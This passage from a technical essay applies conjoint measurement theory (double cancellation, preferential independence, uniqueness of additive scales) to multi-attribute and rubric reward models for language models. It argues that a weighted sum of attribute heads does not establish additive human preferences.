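| 15 right (c₂) | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The rater's answers show that the two combinations with a total of 1 are equally good, as are the three with a total of 2, but the rater has not yet compared the two with a total of 3. If the values are right, then (c₂, b₁) ∼ (c₁, b₂), so the rater must find 15 points in 300 words exactly as good as 12 points in 220 words. This doesn't follow from the earlier answers. If the rater prefers one of the two, no additive values can represent the preferences.

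The general form of this requirement is double cancellation. Write ≽ for "at least as good as". For any three levels a, b, c of one attribute and any three levels x, y, z of the other,

if (a, y) ≽ (b, x) and (b, z) ≽ (c, y), then (a, z) ≽ (c, x).

The name comes from adding the two inequalities that the premises imply. The values of b and y appear on both sides and cancel, leaving the conclusion. Replacing ≽ with ∼ throughout gives the Thomsen condition, the version Bouyssou and Pirlot use in their proof. The check on the summaries is one instance of it.

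Preferential independence does not imply double cancellation. Bouyssou and Pirlot give an order over nine combinations that satisfies independence but has no additive representation. Here is that order with correctness and length as the attributes, and the combinations ranked from 1 (best) to 9 (worst).

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Partly right | 2 | 5 | 8 |
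| Wrong | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The ranks get worse along every row and down every column, so this rater always prefers more correctness and always prefers a shorter response, whatever the level of the other attribute. Wrong and medium (7) ranks above partly right and long (8), so shortening a response from long to medium is worth more than moving from wrong to partly right. Partly right and short (2) ranks above right and medium (3), so shortening a response from medium to short is worth more than moving from partly right to right. If values add, shortening a response from long to short must then be worth more than moving from wrong to right, and wrong and short should rank above right and long. In the table, however, wrong and short (6) ranks below right and long (4).

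Indifference curves show why independence is not enough for additivity. On a graph with correctness on one axis and concision on the other, each curve joins equally good combinations. If preferences are additive, we can stretch and squeeze each axis until all the curves become parallel straight lines. Together with the grid's vertical and horizontal lines, they form the three families of parallel lines on which Debreu based his proof, using a result that the mathematician Gerhard Thomsen had first obtained under stronger assumptions. Stretching the axes can straighten the curves in this way exactly when they satisfy the Thomsen condition. Luce and Suppes remark that if independence were enough, stretching could straighten any set of curves that never cross.

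### The conditions

The rater's preferences must form a weak order, which means they must be complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two responses, x ≽ y or y ≽ x or both. They are transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z. Strict preference, x ≻ y, means that x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not, and x ∼ y means that both hold. It follows that ∼ must be transitive too, which is a demanding condition. A rater may be unable to tell a 300-word summary from a 305-word one, or a 305-word one from a 310-word one, and so on up to 400 words, but still prefer 300 words to 400. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that the same problem arises with rods of nearly equal length, and describe such conditions as idealisations of a perfect experiment.

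Preferential independence concerns what happens when two responses share some of their levels. Take any group J of attributes, and write (x, z) for a response with levels x on the attributes in J and levels z on the rest. The condition is that

if (x, z) ≽ (y, z) for some z, then (x, z′) ≽ (y, z′) for every z′.

Changing the shared levels must never reverse the preference. In Bouyssou and Pirlot's example of a violation, most gourmets prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so their preference between the wines depends on the main course. With two attributes, J can only be a single attribute. With three or more, J can also be a pair, and the condition then covers trade-offs. For example, the number of correct points that makes up for 100 extra words must not depend on how coherent the response is.

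Restricted solvability guarantees that the matching questions have answers. For correctness, it requires that

if (c′, b) ≽ x ≽ (c″, b), then there is a level c such that (c, b) ∼ x.

In the example, if a 400-word summary with 20 points right is better than some target and one with 5 points right is worse, then some number in between must make the summary exactly as good as the target. The condition is "restricted" because it applies only when we have levels on both sides of the target. It doesn't assume that enough of one attribute can make up for any shortfall in another. Bouyssou and Pirlot compare a firm's plan to invest in software with a plan to invest in the cocaine market. Restricted solvability can hold even if no profit would make the cocaine plan as attractive. It can also hold if a reward model's developers think that no amount of concision makes up for dangerous advice.

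The Archimedean condition rules out infinitely large differences. It requires every standard sequence that stays strictly between two levels to be finite. Without it, the equal steps c₁, c₂, c₃, … could continue forever without reaching some better level of correctness. That level would then have no finite value in the chosen unit.

Finally, an attribute is essential if changing its level affects preference in at least one case. An inessential attribute can't be used to measure differences in the other attributes.

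### The theorem for two attributes

For two essential attributes that satisfy restricted solvability, the theorem is as follows. Preferences have an additive representation if and only if they form a weak order and satisfy preferential independence, double cancellation and the Archimedean condition. If v, u and v*, u* are two such representations, then there are numbers α > 0, β and γ such that

v* = αv + β and u* = αu + γ.

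The proof continues the construction from the summaries. Double cancellation ensures that any two combinations on the grid with the same total are equally good, and independence ensures that a combination with a higher total is better. Because 12 points are better than 10, (c₁, b₀) ≻ (c₀, b₀), and by independence (c₁, bₖ) ≻ (c₀, bₖ) for every k. These two combinations have totals of k + 1 and k. Since combinations with the same total are equally good, every combination with a total of k + 1 is better than every combination with a total of k.

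The grid leaves gaps, such as the levels between 12 and 15 points. We fill them by repeating the construction with smaller yardsticks. Restricted solvability guarantees the matches this requires, and the Archimedean condition ensures that the steps reach every level. In the limit, each level has exactly one value once we have chosen the zeros and the unit.

If any of these conditions except restricted solvability fails, the preferences are not additive. Restricted solvability is an extra assumption about the richness of the levels, and additive preferences can violate it.

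Debreu's version makes a different assumption about richness. Wakker (1988) states it in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*. The levels of each attribute must form a connected space, such as an unbroken interval of numbers, and preferences must be continuous, which roughly means that a tiny change in a response can't overturn a strict preference. These assumptions imply restricted solvability and the Archimedean condition, but the reverse is not true. Wakker gives the example of three attributes with levels 1, 2 and 3, where the combination with the higher total is always preferred. The algebraic theorem covers this case, but Debreu's doesn't, because there are no levels between 1 and 2. The algebraic version is therefore the relevant one for rating scales, which have a handful of separate levels.

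(The theorem fixes the scale on the understanding that values add. If we replace every value by its exponential, products reproduce the same order that sums did before.)

### Why a third attribute replaces double cancellation

With at least three essential attributes, double cancellation no longer has to be assumed. Debreu proved this under continuity, and David Krantz, Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky gave the algebraic version in the first volume of *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). The other conditions are the same, except that independence must hold for groups of attributes as well as single ones. The values are again unique up to one shared unit and a separate zero for each attribute.

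It may seem odd that a harder problem needs fewer conditions. The reason is that the third attribute provides a common standard for the other two. Add coherence to the summaries, and choose levels k₀ and k₁ such that the step between them is worth as much as the first step in correctness and the first step in concision:

(c₁, b₀, k₀) ∼ (c₀, b₁, k₀) ∼ (c₀, b₀, k₁).

As before, c₂ and b₂ are the levels for which (c₂, b₀, k₀) ∼ (c₁, b₁, k₀) ∼ (c₀, b₂, k₀). With a third attribute, the check no longer needs its own condition, because it follows from independence and transitivity.

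1. The steps in concision and coherence match when correctness is c₀. By independence they also match when it is c₁, so (c₁, b₁, k₀) ∼ (c₁, b₀, k₁).
2. By the definition of c₂ and transitivity, (c₂, b₀, k₀) ∼ (c₁, b₀, k₁). Both sides have concision b₀. By independence we can change it to b₁ on both sides, which gives (c₂, b₁, k₀) ∼ (c₁, b₁, k₁).
3. The same reasoning with correctness and concision exchanged gives (c₁, b₂, k₀) ∼ (c₁, b₁, k₁).
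4. Both results have the same right-hand side, so (c₂, b₁, k₀) ∼ (c₁, b₂, k₀).

Independence is a stronger condition here than with two attributes because it applies to pairs of attributes. In step 2, for example, it keeps the trade-off between correctness and coherence the same when concision changes. With only two attributes, holding one fixed leaves no trade-off for independence to constrain, so double cancellation must be a separate requirement.

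The derivation also assumes that a suitable level k₁ exists, and Wakker describes a case in which it does not. Three attributes have three levels each, worth −1, 0 and 1 on the first two and −5, 0 and 5 on the third, so no step on the third attribute is small enough to match a single step on either of the others. The rater ranks combinations by their totals, except that when the third attribute is equal, (1, 0) on the first two beats (0, 1) instead of tying with it. These preferences form a weak order and satisfy independence for single attributes and for pairs. But the rater also finds (−1, 0) as good as (0, −1), and (1, −1) as good as (−1, 1). In any additive representation, these two ties imply that (1, 0) ties with (0, 1), so no additive representation exists.

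Wakker uses the example to show that each condition could pass on its own even though the data rule out additivity. A scientist who saw all 27 combinations ranked would find no violation of independence or transitivity. The ranking alone would not show a violation of solvability either, because there might be further levels that the scientist had not seen. Reward models with five or 19 attributes still need a separate test of double cancellation if each attribute has only a few coarse levels. Testing only independence would be safe if the levels were rich enough.

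### One unit for all attributes

Under the theorem, we can change the zero of each attribute separately, but we must change the unit for all attributes together. In the summary example, we could multiply every value by 10, then add 3 to every value for correctness and subtract 1 from every value for concision. Each total t would become 10t + 2, and both the order and the ratios of differences would stay the same. If we doubled only the values for correctness, (c₁, b₀) would have a total of 2 and (c₀, b₁) a total of 1, although the rater finds them equally good.

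A weight gives the value of one step on an attribute's rating scale, in a unit that all the attributes share. In NVIDIA's goodness score, correctness runs from 0 to 4 and has a weight of 0.8. If a developer rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, the weight would have to rise to 3.2 to leave the reward unchanged, so 0.8 doesn't measure how important correctness is. Bouyssou and Pirlot call it a common but critical mistake to set weights by asking whether one attribute is more important than another. That question has no answer, but a developer can answer how much of one attribute makes up for a stated change in another.

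Rubric rewards are a partial exception. A yes-or-no criterion has only one step, so we can meaningfully ask whether satisfying it is worth more than satisfying another. But such comparisons give only an order. The labels in Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics support a larger weight for "Essential" criteria than for "Important" ones, but determining the exact ratio would require evidence about trade-offs.

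Because each attribute's zero can be set separately, which attribute contributes most to a response's reward depends on where the zeros are. Correctness contributes the most to the score of the one-word answer about the pop song, with 3.2 of the 7.6 points, but adding 5 to every coherence value would make coherence the largest contributor without changing any comparison between responses. A breakdown of the difference between two responses doesn't depend on the zeros. The full-sentence answer scores 0.65 less than the one-word answer on the three-term score, and all of that difference comes from helpfulness.

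### What a finite table leaves open

The construction requires a level that matches each target, which a five-level rating scale rarely has. For a rater whose preferences agree perfectly with the goodness score, one step of helpfulness is worth 0.65, which is more than no steps of correctness and less than one step, worth 0.8. No level of correctness matches it, so restricted solvability fails. The Archimedean condition still holds automatically, because a five-level scale has no infinite sequences. The goodness score is still an additive representation of this rater's preferences, but the theorem no longer guarantees that every other additive representation is a positive affine transformation of it.

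Bouyssou and Pirlot use six combinations to show how much the values can change without changing the order. The table below lists the combinations from best to worst, and the attributes are again correctness and length. Both scales give "right" a value of 3, "wrong" 0, "short" 3 and "long" 0.5. They differ only in the value of "partly right", which is 1 on scale A and 2 on scale B.

| Combination | Total on scale A | Total on scale B |
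|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 6 | 6 |
| Partly right, short | 4 | 5 |
| Right, long | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong, short | 3 | 3 |
| Partly right, long | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Wrong, long | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both scales reproduce the order exactly. Moving from partly right to right is worth twice as much as moving from wrong to partly right on scale A, but half as much on scale B, so changing the zero and unit can't turn one scale into the other. The order doesn't constrain the relative size of these two steps. If the difference between short and long is worth just under the difference between wrong and right, "partly right" can be as close to "wrong" or "right" as we like.

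When attributes have more levels, a ranking of their combinations narrows the possible ratio between their step sizes. Suppose coherence is fixed and the rater who agrees with the goodness score ranks all 25 combinations of helpfulness and correctness without error, which settles 300 pairs. Suppose we also know that the steps within each attribute are equal. The ranking then depends only on whether m steps of correctness outweigh n steps of helpfulness, for m and n from 1 to 4. The goodness score makes a step of correctness worth about 1.23 steps of helpfulness, but any ratio between 1 and 4/3 gives the same ranking. If both attributes had 11 levels instead, the ratio would have to lie between 1.20 and 1.25.

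In practice we don't know that the steps are equal, since the argument for an interval scale is meant to establish that as part of its conclusion. If every other value in the goodness score stays fixed, correctness level 2 can contribute anything between 1.45 and 1.75, instead of 1.6, without changing the order of the 25 combinations. The step from level 1 to level 2 can therefore be anywhere from about 0.68 to 1.46 times as large as the step from level 2 to level 3. Letting the other values vary too would widen this range.

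Exact ties are much more informative than strict preferences. With coherence included, the goodness score happens to produce some. Three steps of helpfulness and one of coherence are worth the same as three steps of correctness (1.95 + 0.45 = 2.4), and four steps of helpfulness are worth the same as one of correctness and four of coherence (2.6 = 0.8 + 1.8). If the steps within each attribute are equal, a rater's exact indifference in both cases fixes the ratios of all three weights. A finite table can therefore determine a unique scale, and *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* studies when this happens. But this requires exact matches between steps on different attributes, which Bouyssou and Pirlot expect only exceptionally in a finite table. A rater's inability to decide between two responses doesn't establish an exact match.

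So ratings on five levels can fix an interval scale only approximately, because they confine each ratio of differences to a range. Auriau and colleagues note that infinitely many additive models generally fit a set of preference examples. The range is easy to compute with linear programming. Each strict preference becomes a linear inequality between the unknown values, and each tie becomes an equation. Solving the system shows whether any values satisfy all of these constraints and how far each value can move. If no values do, no additive model fits the comparisons. This test is more thorough than checking independence and double cancellation because, as Bouyssou and Pirlot explain, larger tables can violate more complicated cancellation conditions, and no finite list of conditions is enough for tables of every size.

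## Why a weighted sum in the model does not show that preferences are additive

Premise 5 equates the reward model's weighted head scores with the values that the theorem derives from people's preferences. The model does add its head scores, but this doesn't establish the premise, because a model that adds them can still reproduce an order that no sum of attribute values can represent.

### A reversal that no sum can represent

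Take four responses to one prompt, each either right or wrong and either long or short. Suppose people like a full explanation when the answer is right, but when it is wrong they would rather waste less time on it. From best to worst, their order is: right and long, right and short, wrong and short, wrong and long. (Whether raters really reverse in this way is a question for data. The example only needs it to be possible.)

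Suppose there were a value v for correctness and a value u for length whose sums gave this order. Then

v(right) + u(long) > v(right) + u(short), so u(long) > u(short),

v(wrong) + u(short) > v(wrong) + u(long), so u(short) > u(long).

Both can't be true, so no such values exist. The proof doesn't depend on the sizes of the values, so changing the weights or the spacing of the levels won't help. Applying an increasing function to the total won't help either, because it preserves the order of the sums. The preferences violate preferential independence for length, but a product can represent them. If right is worth 1, wrong −1, long 2 and short 1, the products are 2, 1, −1 and −2, in the correct order.

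Suppose a reward model has a helpfulness head and a verbosity head, and both read the whole response. The helpfulness head scores the four responses 3, 2, 1 and 0. With a weight of 1 on helpfulness and 0 on verbosity, the weighted sums are also 3, 2, 1 and 0, which rank the responses in the same order as people do.

The argument doesn't depend on the zero weight. The next table uses three of the weights from NVIDIA's five-term score. The ratings are invented, and coherence and complexity are the same for all four responses, so those two terms don't affect the comparison.

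| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Verbosity | 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness − 0.4 × verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, long | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4.60 |
| Right, short | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4.50 |
| Wrong, short | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Wrong, long | 0 | 0 | 3 | −1.20 |

The model scores the longer of the two correct answers higher because two extra points from the helpfulness head add 1.3 to its score, while the verbosity penalty subtracts only 1.2.

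### Additivity in the heads comes from the architecture

The same construction works for any order at all. Choose any reward r(x, y), and let every head except one output whatever it likes. Then let the remaining head, with a weight w₁ other than zero, output

h₁ = (r − w₂h₂ − … − wₖhₖ) / w₁.

The weighted sum of the heads is now r. Unless something restricts what the heads may respond to, saying that the reward is a weighted sum of head scores does not rule out any preferences.

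Real reward models restrict the heads very little. In Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a follow-up to HelpSteer2 that adds direct comparisons between responses, all five heads read the same internal state of the language model. Write f for that state, a long list of numbers that depends on the prompt and the entire response, and aₖ for the list of coefficients that head k applies to it. The reward is then

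w₁(a₁ · f) + … + wₖ(aₖ · f) = (w₁a₁ + … + wₖaₖ) · f.

The right-hand side is a single head with a single list of coefficients. After training, a five-attribute model therefore computes its reward as an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model does, by applying one linear function to the state. Conversely, anyone could split an ordinary reward model's coefficients into five lists that sum to the original and call the parts attributes. If adding heads were enough to give a reward an interval scale, every reward model of this design would have one, whatever people's preferences were like. ArmoRM's gate doesn't change this, because its weights are constant for any one prompt. The language model can compute all the interaction between correctness and length before any head is applied.

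Additivity becomes an empirical claim when two further conditions hold. First, each head's score must depend only on its own attribute, so that two equally correct responses get the same score from the correctness head however else they differ. Second, the weighted sums must rank responses in the same order as people do. The first condition alone makes the model additive over the attributes, but the model may still rank responses differently from people. The second is not enough either, because the heads may mix attributes, like the helpfulness head above, whose score rises with length for right answers and falls with length for wrong ones. If both conditions hold, the weighted scores are an additive representation of people's preferences, and if the attributes have rich enough levels, by the theorem it is the only one, up to the choice of zero and unit.

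A developer could check whether the heads are separate by rewriting a response to be longer without changing what it gets right, then seeing whether the correctness head's score moves. The usual training does not enforce this separation. Squared error pulls each head towards the raters' marks, and raters who mark helpfulness may well take everything else into account. Zhang and colleagues also train a Bradley–Terry head on overall preferences alongside the attribute heads. They find that the comparisons improve the attribute heads' ability to rank responses, enough for a model with 7 billion parameters to beat a 70-billion-parameter baseline. However, the score for an attribute such as coherence then depends partly on data about which response people prefer overall.

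Rubric rewards have the same loophole, because the judge can read the whole response for every criterion. Consider a rubric with two criteria, "The answer is right", with weight 2, and "The response explains fully if the answer is right and is brief if it is wrong", with weight 1. The totals for the four responses are 3, 2, 1 and 0, which again matches people's order. The preferences are therefore additive over correctness and this new criterion, even though they are not additive over correctness and length. This may be a sensible way to write a rubric, and one could ask whether the theorem applies to the new pair of attributes. But the result would then give a value to having a suitable length, not to length itself.

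### Additive is not the same as linear

Even if the heads were perfectly separated, the model would be more restrictive than the theorem. The theorem allows the steps on a rating scale to differ in value, whereas a weighted sum of ratings is the special case in which every value function is linear.

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimates the shape of one such function. It uses 115,396 votes from Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous responses to their own prompt and may also reject both. The language model GLM 5.2 scored the factual accuracy of every response from 0 to 10. In the paper's model of how users choose, a response's utility is a sum of terms for its accuracy, for thirteen features such as length and the use of tables, and for the language model that wrote it. Each of the ten steps on the accuracy scale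 can add a different amount of utility, and the only constraint is that a more accurate response is never worse, other things equal.

Their main comparisons are between responses that differ only in accuracy, for a user with average tastes who doesn't reject both. Such a user chooses a perfect score over a 7 in only 57% of cases, and a 7 over a 3 in 73%. Dividing the log odds of each probability p, ln(p / (1 − p)), by the number of points between the two scores gives the average value of a point in that range.

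| Comparison | Win rate | Log odds | Points | Log odds per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 against 7 | 57% | 0.28 | 3 | 0.094 |
| 7 against 3 | 73% | 0.99 | 4 | 0.249 |

A one-point increase between 3 and 7 is worth about 2.6 times as much as one between 7 and 10. Individual steps differ even more. Going from 1 to 2 adds about 1.0 to the log odds, while going from 7 to 8 adds about 0.05.

Using equal steps would give the wrong order as well as the wrong sizes. In the same estimates, making a response one standard deviation longer adds 0.39. Suppose a developer set the weight on accuracy at 0.249 per point, which is right for the range from 3 to 7. The weighted sum would then rank a response with a perfect accuracy score above one that scores 7 but is a standard deviation longer, since 3 × 0.249 = 0.75 is more than 0.39. By the estimates, the top three points together add only 0.29, so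 users slightly prefer the longer response.

This is good evidence against equal steps but no evidence for additivity, because Fradkin and colleagues assume that utility is a sum. They let the value of accuracy vary between prompts and between users, but not with the length of the response, so a reversal like the one in the 2 × 2 example could not show up in their estimates. Their model also multiplies the whole curve by a user's concern for accuracy, so the ratio of 2.6 is by construction the same for everyone who cares about accuracy at all. The curve gives the value of GLM 5.2's scores, which is not quite the value of accuracy, since a second judge often disagreed with GLM 5.2 about responses in the middle of the scale. This matters less for a reward model, because its weights also multiply a model's scores. HelpSteer2's five levels of correctness may have a straighter curve, but the search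 that produced NVIDIA's weights varied only the slopes of straight lines, so it did not test this.

The straight lines in a weighted sum are easy to replace with curves. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had ten language-model judges each score 2,000 responses on one quality, such as truthfulness or conciseness, and predicted an overall rating from the ten scores. A linear model explained 54.4% of the variance in the ratings. A generalised additive model, which adds up one fitted curve per judge, explained 57.5%, and a small neural network, which can also represent interactions between the judges' scores, explained 57.8%. The curves therefore seem to have mattered more than the interactions, but part of the gain over the linear model may come from weighting the judges differently. The paper describes the linear model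 as a regression on the judges' mean score, which would give every judge equal weight.

The overall ratings came from a language model imitating 14 personas, from a child to a chief executive, so the result is about simulated preferences. Each judge also read the whole response, so a sum of curves over judges' scores need not be a sum over attributes. Sprejer and colleagues also distorted the judges' scores in ways that kept their order, such as making the judges harsher or having them avoid extreme scores. The plain average, which is a linear model, lost up to 40% of its explanatory power, and the additive model held up best. A fitted curve can correct for uneven spacing in a judge's scores, but a fixed weight cannot.

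### Nominal and effective weights

Premise 5 also requires the weights to match people's trade-offs, but in a rubric reward the weight that takes effect is the assigned weight times the judge's gain, which differs widely between criteria. Fan and colleagues write the judge's score on criterion k as

Dₖ = aₖ + ΔₖYₖ + εₖ.

Here Yₖ is 1 if the response truly meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, aₖ is the average score of responses that don't meet it, Δₖ is the gain, and εₖ is the remainder.

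Differences in gain can override the rubric. With Mistral-7B as the judge, gains of 31 and 13 are each about one standard deviation from the mean. Suppose a rubric gives three criteria equal weight, and their gains are 31, 13 and 13. At the judge's typical scores, a response that meets only the first criterion gets 31, and a response that meets only the other two gets 26. The first response gets the higher reward, even though the rubric's author wanted meeting two criteria to count for more than meeting one.

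When Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale each criterion's scores so that all gains were equal, the share of response groups that the rewards ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the leftover term, so the criteria that are hardest for the judge to assess add the most noise. The importance weights supplied with the benchmark didn't reliably improve the rankings either. Compared with equal weights, they raised the share of perfectly ranked groups in four of ten settings, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in two.

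A correct ranking in this work means that a response meeting more criteria ranks higher. This standard is itself additive, with equal weights, and the results concern how well a judge's scores recover it, not how people would trade one criterion for another. The equation for Dₖ also holds for any scores, because εₖ is defined as the remainder. By construction, εₖ averages zero among the responses that meet the criterion and among those that don't, but it can still depend on the other criteria. If a judge tends to rate clear writing as more complete, εₖ for completeness rises with clarity, so the completeness score also responds to clarity, and getting the effective weights right would not fix this.

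### Why accurate predictions are weak evidence

A weighted sum can predict people's choices well even when their preferences are not additive, as the 2 × 2 example shows. Any sum that values correctness highly and length slightly ranks the right and long response first, followed by right and short, wrong and long, and wrong and short. The four responses form six pairs, and the sum orders five of them correctly. An accuracy of 83% would look respectable on many benchmarks, but the one error is part of a pattern that no sum can represent.

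Psychologists met this problem long before reward models existed. Robyn Dawes's 1979 paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* reviewed studies in which weighted sums of a few variables predicted outcomes such as students' grades or psychiatric diagnoses better than trained judges did. Even crude weights worked well. In one study, judges' predictions of graduate students' grades at the University of Illinois had a correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Sums with random weights, each given the correct sign, had an average correlation of 0.51, and a sum with equal weights reached 0.60.

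Dawes reviewed one study in which the true rule is known and isn't additive. Yntema and Torgerson published the experiment in 1961. People learned to estimate the values of ellipses that varied in size, eccentricity and greyness. The experimenters set each value by the formula ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k are the levels of the three dimensions. An equally weighted sum correlated with the true values at 0.97, but no additive representation can reproduce the formula's order over a reasonable range of levels. When k is 1, an ellipse with i = 3 and j = 3 is worth 15, and one with i = 1 and j = 6 is worth 13. When k is 5, they are worth 39 and 41. The trade-off between i and j depends on k, so preferential independence fails for that pair. The correlation is still high because the formula and the sum both rise with all three dimensions. If each dimension has levels 1 to 6 and every combination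 occurs once, i + j + k correlates with the formula at 0.97.

Dawes wrote that the true relationships need only be close enough to linear for a linear model to approximate them, and he did not conclude that the world is additive. He thought linear models needed a condition he called conditional monotonicity, which means that each variable can be scaled so that higher values predict better outcomes whatever the other variables are. The ellipses satisfy this condition without being additive. He also noted that the best weights have a "flat maximum", meaning that quite different weights give similar predictions. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and equally spread, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80, although Y has twice the weight of X in the first sum and half in the second. Premise 5 is a claim about such rates of exchange, so a high correlation does little to support it.

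Dawes answered critics of his use of correlations by arguing that most social choices involve picking the better or best of several options, and that correlation is a good measure for this because it reflects ranks so well. This is a fair defence of using weighted sums for best-of-n, but it does not justify interpreting the sizes of the differences between scores.

Correlation can even favour the wrong model over the right one. Birnbaum (1973) had already shown this in *The Devil Rides Again* with two invented tables of error-free data. The first table gives a rating for each combination of two test scores, with eight levels of one and three of the other. Raising the second score from its lowest to its highest level increases the rating from 15 to 25 when the first score is lowest, but reduces it from 36 to 32 when the first score is highest. No additive model can produce this reversal, which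 is the same kind as in the 2 × 2 example. The linear model nevertheless correlated with the data at 0.930. A multiplicative model, fitted in the way that was then usual, correlated at only 0.899, although the data fit a product rule exactly if the zero points of the scales are moved.

In Birnbaum's other table, the data are perfectly additive, but the linear model fits worse than the multiplicative one. Both cues take the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and each doubling of either cue adds one point to the rating. The linear model's correlation with the ratings was 0.933, because it treats the step from 8 to 16 as eight times the step from 1 to 2. The multiplicative model's correlation was 0.998. A researcher who chose between the models by correlation would have rejected additivity for this table and accepted it for the first, where it fails. Birnbaum recommended plotting the ratings against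 one cue, with a separate curve for each level of the other. Parallel curves mean that the ratings are additive. If only the order of the ratings has meaning, curves that aren't parallel prove little, since rescaling the ratings might make them parallel, but curves that cross as they do in his first table rule out any additive representation.

Results for reward models are also hard to interpret. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained one version of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on all five HelpSteer2 attributes and another on the helpfulness ratings alone. The five-attribute version scored 92.4 on RewardBench and the helpfulness version scored 93.0, a small difference, and the five-attribute version did better in one of the benchmark's four categories. But the helpfulness version has one head and doesn't sum attribute scores, so a score in the low nineties is hardly evidence of additive structure.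 It is also little evidence about the scale of a model's outputs. The group's best Bradley–Terry model scored 94.1 with rewards that ran from −33.5 to about 2.7 on the benchmark's responses, whereas the regression models' scores typically stay between 0 and 4.

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, held a judge's verdicts on each criterion fixed and changed only how they were combined. They compared a flat weighted sum with one that first combines related criteria into groups, and tried both with and without an alternative weighting scheme. Relative to the flat sum, accuracy at picking the preferred response of a pair changed by between −1.67 and +0.27 percentage points. Qian and colleagues conclude that the design of the criteria matters more than the aggregation. However, both methods are additive, because a weighted average of weighted averages is still a weighted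 average. Grouping the criteria only redistributes the weights, so given Dawes's flat maximum, we would expect small changes.

Accuracy on pairs may also be too insensitive a measure, since changing the shape of the value functions can matter a good deal even when that accuracy hardly changes. Fan and colleagues' own method clips each score to an interval fitted to the current group of responses before adding the scores. Within a group, the reward is still a sum over criteria, but it is no longer linear in the judge's scores. With Qwen3.6-27B as the judge and six responses per prompt, clipping raised accuracy on pairs only from 93.4% to 94.0%, but it raised the share of groups ranked entirely correctly from 37.0% to 42.1%. Mistral-7B's score on a writing benchmark rose from 43.3 to 45.8 after GRPO with the unclipped sum as its reward, and to 52.2 with the clipped sum.

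How much a benchmark can reveal also depends on which pairs it contains. RewardBench's reasoning category pairs correct responses with incorrect ones. In the 2 × 2 example, four of the six pairs do this, and any sum that gives correctness enough weight ranks all four correctly, whether it rewards or penalises length. Finding the reversal requires the other two pairs, which compare a short response with a long one when both are correct and when both are incorrect.

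## Whether the attributes are separate components of a response

The four responses in the 2 × 2 example are easy to write because a text can be right or wrong and long or short in any combination. Premise 2 requires that all the attributes on the list can be combined this freely. Premise 1 requires the list to include everything about a response that affects people's preferences. It is hard to satisfy both premises. A broad attribute such as helpfulness makes the list more complete, but nobody can change how helpful a response is without changing something else about it.

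### Components and overall verdicts

Length is a component of a response. A program can count the words without judging the response's quality, and a writer can add or cut words without changing the answer. Helpfulness is a judgment of the whole response, and Wang, Dong and colleagues call it an "overall quality rating" in HelpSteer2's annotation guidelines. In their pop song example, the full-sentence answer scores one point lower on helpfulness than "No", and the only other attributes of the five on which the two answers differ are complexity and verbosity. The helpfulness score therefore already reflects complexity, verbosity or both.

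Some of HelpSteer2's other attributes aren't pure components either. The guidelines define verbosity relative to what the user would expect, so two responses of the same length can get different verbosity ratings. Correctness also covers completeness. Coherence includes avoiding repetition, and repetition can also make a response verbose.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a family of open language models, describes a judge model that scores responses from 1 to 5 on aspects including truthfulness and helpfulness. The helpfulness rubric gives a 1 to any response with significant inaccuracies, however much information it provides, and requires accuracy for a 3, 4 or 5. A completely hallucinated response therefore cannot get top marks for helpfulness under this rubric.

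Suppose helpfulness marks recorded people's overall preferences perfectly. Premise 1 would hold trivially, because we could tell from the marks alone which response people prefer. But no other attribute would make any difference once helpfulness was fixed, so all the others would be inessential in the theorem's sense. With only one essential attribute there are no trade-offs, and the order of its levels gives only an ordinal scale.

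HelpSteer2 comes fairly close to this. When Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had annotators compare the two responses to each prompt, the preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness marks. (The annotators had rated the responses just before comparing them, so they may partly have been trying to be consistent.)

A weighted sum that includes a verdict, such as helpfulness, counts some components twice. In HelpSteer2, a response with one more point of correctness has on average about 0.94 more points of helpfulness. The goodness score weights correctness by 0.8 and helpfulness by 0.65, so these two terms together add 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.94, or about 1.41, instead of 0.8. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an example of double counting in a rubric. One response explains the benefits and drawbacks of longer hours, but a less informative one scores higher because its recommendation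 satisfies three overlapping criteria. ArmoRM's 19 heads include two for helpfulness and several for overall quality. Wang, Xiong and colleagues kept similar attributes separate because different judges had rated them under different guidelines.

### Correlation and preferential independence

The table gives HelpSteer2's figures for each attribute. HelpSteer2 measures agreement between annotators with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

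| Attribute | Mean (0 to 4) | Correlation with helpfulness | Agreement, first collection | Agreement, final dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.87 | 1 | 0.465 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 2.96 | 0.943 | 0.472 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 3.64 | 0.498 | 0.169 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 1.70 | 0.181 | 0.293 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 2.00 | 0.060 | 0.342 | 0.548 |

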